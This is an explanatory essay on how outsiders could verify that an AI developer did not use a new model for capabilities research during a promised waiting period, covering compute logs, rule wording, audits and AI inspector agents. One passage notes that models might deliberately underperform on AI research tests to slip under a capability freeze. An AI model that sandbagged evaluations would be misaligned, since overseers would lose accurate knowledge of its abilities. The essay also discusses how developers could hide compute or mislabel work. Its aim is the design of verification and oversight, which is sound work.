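# Proving that a trained model was not used for prohibited internal tasks

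## What has to be proved, and to whom

AI companies use their most capable models in-house, often before outsiders can buy access to them. A company may promise not to use a model for certain kinds of internal work, such as research that would make the next model more capable. Proving to an outsider that the company kept this promise is a separate problem from keeping it, and draws on auditing, cryptography, chip design and whistleblower law.

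The developer (called the prover in technical papers) runs the model and wants to show that it followed the rule. It has to convince the verifier, which may be an auditor, a regulator, a rival company or another state. What counts as proof depends heavily on which of these the verifier is.

### Models, chips and records

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, chips process large amounts of data and adjust the weights step by step until the model's outputs are good enough. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. Inference means running the model to get an output, without changing its weights. The output may be a one-line answer or several hours of work by an AI agent writing and testing code. A ban on using a model for research is therefore mostly a ban on certain kinds of inference, although a model can also help train another one,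 for instance by writing examples for it to learn from.

Training a model and using it to answer requests both run on the same specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies measure this work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so a thousand GPUs running for two weeks use 336,000 GPU-hours. A single job on the chips is called a workload, whether it answers a request or trains a model.

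A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed, public procedure computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a good procedure nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give a verifier the hash of today's usage records while keeping the records private. If an inspector opens the records a month later and the hash still matches, nobody has rewritten them in between. A hash handed over early for this purpose is called a commitment, and it doesn't show that the records were true when someone wrote them.

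Internal use means running a model for any of the developer's own purposes, whether or not customers can use the same model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, defines "internal deployment" more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. The report acknowledges a "significant information gap" about how companies use their own models, and says a growing number of advanced systems will likely stay inside the company, possibly for as long as they are in use. An outsider who wants to check a promise about internal use therefore starts with very little information.

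Most of this debate is about automated AI research, an internal use in which models do part of the work of building better models. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists it as a development that could amplify other dangers, including losing control of AI systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's own models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

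### The 14-day wait

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company and its competitors should slow down because work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with capabilities. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined a possible law for frontier AI companies and described steps that Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. In one of these steps, Anthropic promises to keep every new model that is more capable than those before it out of "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after its training (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

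*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer. He would like the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström thinks the 14 days are absurdly short. Safety and security work can still use the model during the wait, as Parekh (2026) mentions in *AI*, and this exception matters more for the question of proof than the length of the wait does.

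A verifier has to learn what the new model was used for, because the exception allows it to run all day throughout the two weeks, on the same chips and for some of the same staff who would otherwise use it for capabilities research. If Anthropic had promised to leave the model switched off for those two weeks, the verifier would have to establish only that no chip was running it, and even that would be hard.

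Outsiders could not tell from the date of a company's next model whether it had waited, either. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, models a 14-day wait that stays in force throughout the coming period of rapid progress. In the model, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland considers this a real if modest gain. But schedules shift by more than that for other reasons. In the essay Lifland was responding to, Amodei postponed the start of Anthropic's next big training run by at least six weeks.

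Competition is much of the reason anyone would want proof that a company has kept a voluntary, unprompted promise. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies at the latest count, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. A reliable way to check a competitor's restraint would be one of them, because a company loses less by waiting if it can see that its rivals are waiting too.

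Anthropic once had a policy of stopping training if its models crossed a certain threshold and it could not be certain they were safe, but it dropped that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic changed the policy in public, which is different from breaking a promise in secret, and checking records would not have prevented it. Still, the change suggests why an outsider might hesitate to treat the announcement of a wait as evidence that the wait is happening.

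### Three claims inside one negative

To prove that something never happened, Anthropic has to account for every occasion on which it might have, whereas one good example is enough to prove that something did happen. For instance, it could show that its new model took a safety test on the third day by producing the transcript.

The structure is easier to see in symbols. Let *U* be the set of all uses of the model during the 14 days, and *R* the set of records that the developer kept. The verifier wants to know that nothing in *U* was capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable. The developer can present only *R*. Getting from *R* to *U* takes three claims:

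- Accuracy: every record in *R* correctly describes the use it stands for, including which model ran, on what input and with what output.
- Permission: none of the uses recorded in *R* was capabilities research.
- Completeness: every use in *U* has a record in *R*.

The conclusion follows if and only if all three hold. A log with an entry for every job proves little if some entries name an older model than the one that ran. An accurate and complete log may record a prohibited project, such as filtering training data for the next model. And a log that shows no prohibited work on one computing cluster does not show how a second copy of the weights was used on another.

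*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the problem in much the same way. It sets two goals for verification. The first is to verify that declared (self-reported) uses of computing comply with the rules. This requires checking that models and their outputs were produced as the developer says, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules demand. The second is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, which requires accounting for the activity of every known AI data center and ruling out hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The paper's subgoals correspond to the three claims, as do the main mechanisms that researchers have proposed.

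| Claim | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | Mechanisms that serve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Models and outputs came about as declared | Commitments; recomputation (running a logged workload again on separate machines to see whether the same output follows); attestation (a statement signed by hardware about which code or model ran on it) |
| Permission | Declared models, data and code have the required properties | A precise wording of the ban; logs that sort internal use by purpose; an auditor's reading of a random sample |
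| Completeness | Known data centers accounted for, no hidden ones | Compute accounting (matching declared workloads against the full capacity of the declared chips); network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable; checks for work moved elsewhere |

Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowers and interviews with staff can produce evidence on any of the subgoals. Outside evaluators with "employee-like access" can, in principle, do the same. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has already brought in such evaluators from METR and two other organizations.

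The framework fits the 14-day wait imperfectly. Baker and colleagues had large-scale activity in mind, which they define as thousands of AI chips in use for multiple months. A forbidden use during a two-week wait could be far smaller, and the smaller it is, the more precise the accounting has to be. For example, one percent of the capacity of a hypothetical 100,000-GPU cluster over 14 days is 336,000 GPU-hours, the same as 1,000 GPUs running continuously.

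They also wrote about rules on models, data and code. A verifier can often test whether such rules were followed, for example by checking that a training run stayed under a given number of operations or that a model scored below a given level on a risk evaluation. Anthropic's promise instead depends on what research is "aimed at". Two engineers could send the model the same request, one to make a safety monitor faster and the other to make the next model faster, and no test on the request alone would tell them apart. For a promise of this kind, their framework helps less with permission than with the other two claims.

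Completeness has a different weakness, which is that the developer decides what goes into the records. Anthropic's published safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in the September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Longer reports do not solve this problem, so the verifier needs some source of information that the developer does not edit, such as a count of the chips or a device on the cable.

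Opening everything to the verifier might resolve these difficulties, but it would reveal the code, data and research ideas in the records of a frontier company's internal work, and access to the machines may put the weights at risk of theft. An auditor bound by contract might see much of this material, but a competitor or a foreign government cannot. Baker and colleagues therefore treat confidentiality as a requirement for any scheme, and much of the technical work on verification is aimed at letting someone check a record without reading it.

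### How much the verifier distrusts the developer

The three claims are the same for every verifier, but the amount of evidence needed for each claim depends on what the verifier suspects. It helps to distinguish three cases.

In the mildest case, the company is honest but may make mistakes. For example, an automated pipeline might use the newest model by default and clean training data with it for a weekend. The company wants to find this out as much as the verifier does. Ordinary logs, a clear rule and a second person checking a sample of the entries help a lot here, because nobody is forging anything. People may still forget to log some uses, but comparing the logs with the company's own billing or scheduling data would catch many of the gaps.

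The next case is a company that would not falsify a record but is under pressure to classify work generously. Baker and colleagues observe that even well-meaning actors have competitive incentives to give safety a lower priority, and Anthropic is under clear pressure of this kind. It went public in November 2026, its shares soon dipped below the offering price, and The Straits Times took the gap between the 14-day wait it adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of what investors expect. If a team uses the new model during the wait to make AI agents more reliable on long tasks, that might count as safety work, but it would also make the next model more useful. If the team files it under safety, every entry in the log can be true. Checks based on hashes, reruns and signed statements from hardware will all pass, since the dispute is about the label. It helps to fix the definition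 of safety work in advance and have a reader from outside the company decide the close cases.

The hardest case is a developer with a state behind it that cheats in secret. It can write false records and commit to them on time. It may have data centers that it never declared, suppliers willing to tamper with chips, and staff who are loyal or afraid. Baker and colleagues set out to find methods that would work even against states determined to hide violations. They think six largely independent layers of verification could eventually do it, based on security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and people. They also say that the chip-based and device-based layers can probably be circumvented until there has been substantial progress in research and development. The layers that rely on people could be ready sooner, but how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices there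 are and how loyal they remain. (Between this case and the previous one is the developer that cheats only when it expects to get away with it, which cryptographers call a covert adversary.)

The same evidence can support different conclusions depending on how the company behaves. An auditor might draw a thousand entries at random from Anthropic's log of the 14 days and find no capabilities research in any of them. If the company is honest, that is good evidence that violations were rare or absent. If it labels borderline work as permitted, the result is useful only if the auditor read the underlying work as well as the labels. If it is cheating with a state's backing, the result shows only that the log looks clean, because the company may have fabricated the entries.

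A refusal to cooperate also means something different under an international agreement than under a voluntary promise. Baker and colleagues point out that such an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, and that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume the worst from it. A company that made a voluntary promise has not agreed to either of these terms.

Which case applies depends on the verifier as much as on the developer's character. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety. If the two countries agreed on a waiting period, Chinese inspectors would have little reason to regard Anthropic as an honest firm that sometimes makes mistakes. They would see an American company backed by its government, and they would want the kind of proof that the United States would want from a Chinese laboratory.

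## How the wording of the ban decides what must be checked

Anthropic's promise forbids a kind of work, so a verifier has to judge what each use of the new model was for. Other proposed rules set limits on the model's age, release status or test results, or on the share of computing that goes to research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody yet knows what "pacing" AI development would mean in practice, and the proposals do differ a lot in what an auditor would have to find out.

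| What the rule restricts | Example | What the verifier must learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | No model may do capabilities research | The purpose of every use |
| Age | For 30 days after the developer registers a model, it may use the model only for safety tests | Which model ran, when the developer registered it, and whether the exempt jobs were really tests |
| Release status | Only models that the public can use may do AI research | Which model did the research, and whether the public has the same one |
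| Share of computing | Capabilities research may take up at most 15% of computing | The purpose of every large use, and the total amount of computing |
| Approved list | Only models that passed certain tests may run | Which model ran, whether it is the one that took the tests, and whether the results were honest |

### Rules about the purpose of the work

The main advantage of banning capabilities research is that the ban targets exactly the work people are worried about. But the purpose of a job depends on what staff do with the output, which they may not use until much later. Suppose a team has the new model write 10,000 hard programming problems to test whether a safety monitor notices when other models cheat on them. Six months later, another team trains the next model on the same problems. Whoever labeled the original job "safety" did so honestly, but the job still contributed to capabilities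 research.

The company also knows far more than the verifier about what its research is good for. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of tentative proposals for regulation, the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. The reasons it gives are this gap in information and "real ambiguity", since most research will probably be a mixture of the two.

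A ban can narrow the dispute by listing particular activities instead of prohibiting "capabilities research". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources out of those activities. The verifier would still have to decide whether a given job counts as one of the listed activities.

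### Rules about which model ran

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes a rule that would mostly require checking when a model was used rather than for what purpose. The developer regularly takes checkpoints from training and sends an auditor the hash of each one. For the next X days, the developer may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. Wang suggests that a legislative body initially set X at 10 and possibly raise it to 90.

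Say X is 30 and the developer files a hash on March 1. If the log shows that those weights were used on March 20 to summarize a meeting, the developer has broken the rule, whatever the meeting was about. The verifier needs the filing date and good evidence of which weights ran. Recomputation or attestation could in principle provide that evidence.

The exemptions mean that the verifier must again check the purpose of some jobs, though far fewer. During the wait, it has to check that everything the developer calls safety testing was safety testing. Wang also allows the developer to keep training the checkpoint and does not count this as internal use. This exemption is broader than it looks, because much of modern training consists of running the model. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training process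 uses the grades to adjust the weights. The verifier would have to confirm that the attempts were used to train the checkpoint itself and not some other model.

Wang considered also blocking further training but decided against it. Developers would then have a reason to take out fewer checkpoints for testing, and research ideas would pile up unused until training resumed. An emergency exemption lets the auditor release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage. The standards or legislative body later confirms or revokes the decision. This exemption should be the easiest to police, since the auditor knows about every use.

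Someone must also decide which models the rule covers. Wang's proposal would cover a model family once any of its checkpoints is above an absolute floor and "substantially more capable" than the last model to finish its wait. A developer that wrongly says its model is not covered would face a penalty. So the verifier needs capability measurements as well as a list of hashes. It may also need to judge similarity, because Wang mentions counting the wait from an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the one in use. That would spare the developer a new wait after every small correction, but the verifier couldn't use hashes to judge similarity, because any correction changes the hash.

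The AI Futures Project suggests a nine-month lag that depends on a model's use as well as its age. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research, but newer models could do anything else. A company could give its newest model to the legal department on the first day. The auditor would have to look at what each newer model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group thinks this is "doable with some iteration". It would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

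A ban based on release status has the advantage that outsiders can see which models have been released. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (2026), Brinton proposes that AI companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Brinton calls this policy clear but says it would not slow progress enough on its own. The rule would have made a difference this year. Brinton calculates from a chart in METR's November report on Anthropic that the company's best internal model led its best public one by an average of about 5 points on the chart's capability index from late February to late September.

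Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds a rule that no model may help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let customers use a model, it should trust them even less when the model is building the next one.

But a public model may differ from the internal one. Patel would allow Anthropic to use its Mythos model for research once Fable, its safeguarded public counterpart, had been released, and suggests that public models might sensibly refuse to do frontier machine-learning research. If the company trains the refusals into the weights, the two versions have different hashes and differ in the ability the rule covers. The verifier would need a standard for when two versions count as the same model.

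An approved list makes permission depend on test results. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) describes one version, called a "freeze", in which regulators choose a capability level and no model above it may do AI research. Wang raises the possibility of ending the wait when the developer meets some condition instead of on a fixed date. If the condition were a set of safety tests, a model would get on the list by passing them.

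The verifier must then confirm that the tested weights are the ones that later ran, which a hash can do if the log is accurate. The test result may still be misleading, because a company under a freeze benefits when its model does badly. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might make models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research ability. It thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training a model further on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

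How much an approved list simplifies verification depends on what unapproved models may do. If they may run only to take the tests, the verifier can ignore the purpose of all other work. If they are banned only from AI research, as under the freeze, the verifier has to classify their work just as it would under the nine-month lag.

Rules about models still require a complete account of the company's computing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) lists what an auditor would have to do to verify a delay on internal use. The auditor would have to check that no internal job runs a restricted model, distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs, and account for all of the company's computing. The auditor would also have to rule out that the company is bringing in research done through public models, whether its own or a competitor's.

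### A cap on the share of computing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how much capabilities research a company does, whichever model does it. Companies would sort all their computing into categories, publish each category's share, and move computing out of capabilities research. In the paper's illustration, capabilities work falls from 66% of the total to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises to 51%. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by about a year.

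Small auditing mistakes may matter little under a cap. If a company uses 10 million GPU-hours in two weeks, a 15% cap allows 1.5 million for capabilities research. If the auditor misses one job of 15,000 GPU-hours, the true share is 15.15% instead of 15%, which hardly matters. Under a total ban, the same job would be a violation.

The drawback is that the verifier has to classify all of the company's computing, including the work of old models that an age rule would ignore. Systematic errors do far more damage than scattered ones. For example, if the company reports that 15% of its computing is capabilities research but labels another 10% as something else, the true share is 25%. The reported total for computing must also be accurate, because overstating it makes the research share look smaller.

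The AI Futures Project proposes minimums for permitted work to achieve the same goal. A company might have to devote at least 70% of its computing to outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the customers were genuine and could check the safety share by looking for publications.

### Where to draw the line around capabilities research

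Dean and Larsen define capabilities computing as computing with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also helps safety. Its core is experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" and that the category has many edge cases.

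Dean and Larsen's own categories can conflict. The general definition covers work with *any* positive effect on capabilities, but research counts as non-capabilities work if its side benefits for capabilities are "minimal", and internal inference counts as safety work if it has no "significant" ones. A project with a small but real benefit for capabilities therefore falls under the general definition, but may also qualify as non-capabilities or safety work. Dean and Larsen reply that the exact definition matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains out of computing in the non-capabilities category. That answer is reasonable for a cap, but less helpful to someone checking a two-week ban, who has to decide whether particular jobs are allowed.

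Safety research that also raises capability is the hardest case. Under the "any positive effects" definition, making agents more reliable on long tasks is capabilities research, even if the team sincerely considers it safety research.

The overlap also affects whether a fixed division of computing is a good idea. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company dividing its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, the company loses little by committing to constant shares before anyone knows what safety methods will be available, unless safety work also advances capability.

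Any waiting period must include evaluations, since its purpose is to test the model. But researchers can also use the scores to learn which changes to the training worked. Dean and Larsen put evaluations under internal inference, which they then divide into capabilities and safety, so calling a task an "evaluation" does not settle whether it is prohibited. A verifier would want to know who received the results and whether they used them to plan the next training run.

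Everyday coding help raises a similar problem far more often. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, a coding agent that speeds up a training program is doing capabilities work because it supports training, while one that repairs the payroll website is not. Shared tools fall between the two. If an agent fixes the software that assigns jobs to chips, safety and capabilities teams both get their results sooner, so the phrase "any positive effects" would seem to cover the fix. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, which also forbids newer models from assisting with AI research, would probably cover it too.

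Generating training data is on Dean and Larsen's core list, but the case is less clear when the data are for a classifier that detects misuse, because the classifier makes the company's products safer without making its main model more capable. The AI Futures Project notes that companies could also generate data before a restriction takes effect and use them later. The verifier therefore needs to determine which model was eventually trained on the data.

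Customer traffic is the most unusual of these cases because the customer decides what the model does. An ordinary conversation with a customer is not capabilities research, but the company may later train on it. Dean and Larsen separate out the customer traffic that is used for training, including conversations that the company paraphrases first. In their illustration, this traffic takes up 2% of computing, which they add to the 64% for capabilities research to reach the 66% total. The AI Futures Project instead proposes that companies agree not to train on any customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

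This matters for a promise like Anthropic's if the company releases a model during the wait. Serving customers in those two weeks would not be research, but the conversations could help train the next model a month later. The promise would need to state whether such use is allowed, and the verifier would have to follow the data after the wait ended to see whether it happened.

### Broad bans and narrow bans

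The easiest definition to apply counts all of a company's work as capabilities activity. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition: restricting the activities must substantially slow AI progress, this must remain true when companies reframe their work to avoid the label, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify a given activity. They point out that counting everything would satisfy all three. They look for a narrower definition because they want companies to be able to use their remaining computing power for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information.

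When in doubt, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than allow real capabilities research. If the boundaries prove too hard to judge, they would consider removing the exceptions for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They also treat work that uses little computing power as negligible.

These choices suit a cap better than a ban. Under a 15% cap, safety research that an auditor wrongly counts as capabilities research can still go ahead if it fits within the 15%, but a total ban would stop it. The assumption about small jobs is also riskier during a two-week wait. A new model might need only a few GPU-hours to suggest which of ten expensive experiments is worth running, and the older model could then do the rest of the work.

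A narrow ban protects more safety work, but it gives a company under pressure more ways to describe its research as permitted. Dean and Larsen say that misclassifying computing used for capabilities work is one of the attacks that worry them most, and that it can happen without explicit deception.

Publication is a partial solution. If a company must publish the code and results of everything it files under safety, as the AI Futures Project proposes, it funds any capabilities research hidden there but its competitors share the benefits. The auditor can then check whether the company published the work instead of judging its purpose. The group concedes that this could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best code and algorithms out of experiments they had to publish. It suggests starting with 5% of computing for this research, which would be tolerable even if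 all of it went to capabilities, and letting auditors approve exceptions.

Rules that are easier to check may also restrain developers less. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposed wait. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland and Dean think caps on research computing are about as good as delays on using new models, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A developer under both rules would have to prove which models it used for research and how much computing that research used.

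## Logging internal use and sorting it by purpose

Evidence about which models did research, and how much computing the research took, has to start with the developer's own records of what its chips were doing. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development needs such records, even proposals that never mention computing, because a company could do whatever a rule forbids on chips that nobody effectively monitors, or mislead auditors about the chips they do monitor. Auditors therefore always have to check both that the computing they can see was used as the company says and that there is no other computing.

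This argument also applies to rules about safeguards. Suppose a law requires companies to monitor their AI agents, and forbids large training runs at any company that has not set up the monitoring. Enforcing the ban on training requires making sure that none of the company's data centers is doing a large run, and enforcing the monitoring requirement requires making sure the company has not switched off the monitoring on hidden chips. Lifland's only exceptions to the argument are extreme measures such as shutting off the chips.

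A rule that only delays training runs might require less information about how a company uses its computing, but Lifland thinks it would work badly. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, and the company could use them all at once when it ended. Before then, China could steal the unused algorithms, or they could spread to other developers. A rule that slows the research itself requires knowing how much computing goes to research.

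Lifland states medium confidence in all this. The case for looking for other computing is very strong, since a company could use a hidden cluster to evade any rule. The case for sorting all computing by purpose is weaker, because if a rule barred a new model from all internal use, the auditor would mainly need to know which model each job used. Purpose does matter under Anthropic's 14-day wait, because safety teams may use the new model during that time.

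### What goes into the log

Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of all the computing it uses, with an entry for every workload. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of workload.

| Field | Research and development (R&D) job | Customer request | Internal request | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
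| User | Owner of the job | API key or login | API key | Owner of the job |
| Model | Not required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | Not required | Yes, unless under zero data retention | Yes, unless under zero data retention | Yes, unless the input is under zero data retention |
| Whether it feeds into training | Not required | Yes | Yes | Not required |
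| Links | Workloads and agents it started; the agent that started it | None | AI research jobs it launched | Workloads it monitors |

An API key is a string that identifies the account sending a request. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A transcript is the full text of an exchange. Under zero data retention, the company does not keep transcripts.

The proposal's sample database illustrates what an auditor would see. In one entry, the user "mchen" runs train.py on the dataset web-mix-v9 for 96,000 GPU-hours. In another, someone with an internal key uses the model m6-preview to process 6.2 million tokens. To check the 14-day wait, an auditor would pull every entry for the new model from those two weeks, set aside customers' requests, and work out what the rest were for.

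The links between records may be the most useful part of the log. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a training program is slow, and the agent launches twelve test runs. The conversation might use less than one GPU-hour, and the test runs might use thousands. The links let a reviewer see that the new model was directing the experiments. Otherwise, the reviewer would see a short chat in one place and twelve experiments in another, possibly under a different user's name.

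R&D entries do not have to name a model, which is a gap when the rule being checked is about models. Dean and Larsen count evaluations, and a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, as internal inference, so most uses of an existing model should get an entry that names it. But one of the sample R&D entries records a program called evals.py running on data called rl-envs-v2 for 12,400 GPU-hours. The program's name suggests a test, while the data's name suggests training tasks. An auditor would have to read the code to find out which model ran and why.

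### From GPU-hours to percentages

A large developer owns several kinds of chips, and an hour on a new chip provides more computing than an hour on an old one. Dean and Larsen would convert everything into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. The conversion rate can change the share of computing attributed to each purpose. If research used 100,000 hours on new chips and customers used 100,000 hours on H100s, research's share would be 67% with a new chip counted as two H100s and 75% with it counted as three. Both rates could be defensible, depending on which operations the company measures, so Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their rates.

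Next the company sorts its workloads into capabilities research and everything else, and estimates how much capacity was idle. Idle capacity includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented companies, only one of which is slowing down.

| Use of computing | No slowdown | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
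| Customer traffic that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share. Internal inference has no row of its own, although the proposal defines it as a category, so it is presumably counted in the two R&D rows. This hardly matters for a cap on research. But the percentages can't show whether a particular new model helped with any of the research, so an auditor checking that needs the database.

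An auditor would also need compute accounting to check the idle row, because a log of workloads cannot show that nothing ran during those hours. On a hypothetical 100,000-GPU cluster, 7% of two weeks is about 2.4 million GPU-hours.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a measurement of how the company divides its computing. Safety work took about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI R&D between July 13 and 20, and R&D driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The safety share is close to that of the invented company in the "no slowdown" column, where non-capabilities research is 4 of the 68 points that go to R&D, or about 6%. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is roughly consistent with that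 column too. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of an $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, though dollars and GPU-hours may not divide the same way.

Anthropic calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This claim is more plausible for total computing than for how it is split between purposes. An outsider can count chips, but the 6% figure depends on which projects Anthropic considered safety work. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor these measurements from inside the company.

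The share of computing can also be a poor guide to how much a model contributes. By another measure in the same report, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading includes consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take, and a model can make such a decision with very little computing.

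### What the company publishes and what the auditor checks

Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, covering that period. It would give the percentages and conversion rates, and explain how the company made the estimate and how the auditor checked it. It would also list possible mistakes and discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, with an estimate of the error rate. Finally, it would describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category. The company would choose these at random, with each project's chance of selection roughly proportional to the computing it used.

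The project descriptions let outsiders question how projects were classified, even if they cannot tell whether 11% is the right figure for non-capabilities research. For example, an AI researcher at another company could read that one of the 30 projects "improves reliability on long coding tasks" and ask why it is on the list. This check depends on how accurate and informative the descriptions are, and an auditor would want to compare them with the code and transcripts.

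Under the proposal, companies would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and later move it somewhere with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be very sure they were not lying. Executives could still lie, and staff could still conspire without the leadership knowing. Under the proposal, companies should also state outright that they are not misclassifying capabilities work or using outside computing to get around the disclosed figures.

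A third-party auditor then has the two jobs that Lifland describes. The first is to check the computing it can see, by tracing the published percentages back through the conversion rates and categories to individual entries, and then to evidence of what ran. The second is to search for other computing, which the auditor cannot do by starting from the database, because a company that hid a cluster would leave that cluster out.

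### How a reviewer decides what a transcript was for

Dean and Larsen would use a mixture of AI and human classification. There is too much text for people to classify alone. That one sample entry has 6.2 million tokens, or more than 4.6 million words at about three-quarters of a word per token, and would take someone nearly eight weeks to read full-time.

One sensible approach is to have an AI classifier read every transcript first and assign it to a category, using the written definition of capabilities research. Human reviewers would then review the uncertain cases and the ones linked to large jobs, and reread a random sample of the rest to estimate how often the classifier was wrong.

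A reviewer will often be unable to tell the purpose from the transcript alone, since a request to speed up a program can read the same whichever team it serves. The reviewer then has to follow the links to the job that used the faster program. Sometimes that job will not exist yet, and the reviewer can only mark the purpose as unknown.

Another problem is that the developer may not want an outside verifier to read the transcripts. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design for agreements between rival states in which AI models called "inspector agents" examine the records on isolated machines inside the developer's data center. The machines first rerun the recorded work to check that the record is accurate, and then an inspector agent looks for prohibited uses. The design requires at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the developer,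 one by the verifier and one by a third party, and all must agree before any result is released. The result can be just a list of hashes pointing to suspicious records.

Cankaya lists some precedents for inspector agents. Anthropic's Clio system analyzes how customers use Claude and passes only high-level summaries to the company's staff. Anthropic chose not to connect it to automatic enforcement. In a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Claude that gives a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind the verdict. Their demonstration used readings such as power and temperature to tell training from inference and to estimate a model's size, but it did not judge what the work was for.

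Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is an approved model doing prohibited work. A new model doing capabilities research during Anthropic's wait is an example. The design leaves open which software and criteria to use to recognize such violations, and Cankaya says that deciding whether an output is evidence of a prohibited use takes judgment.

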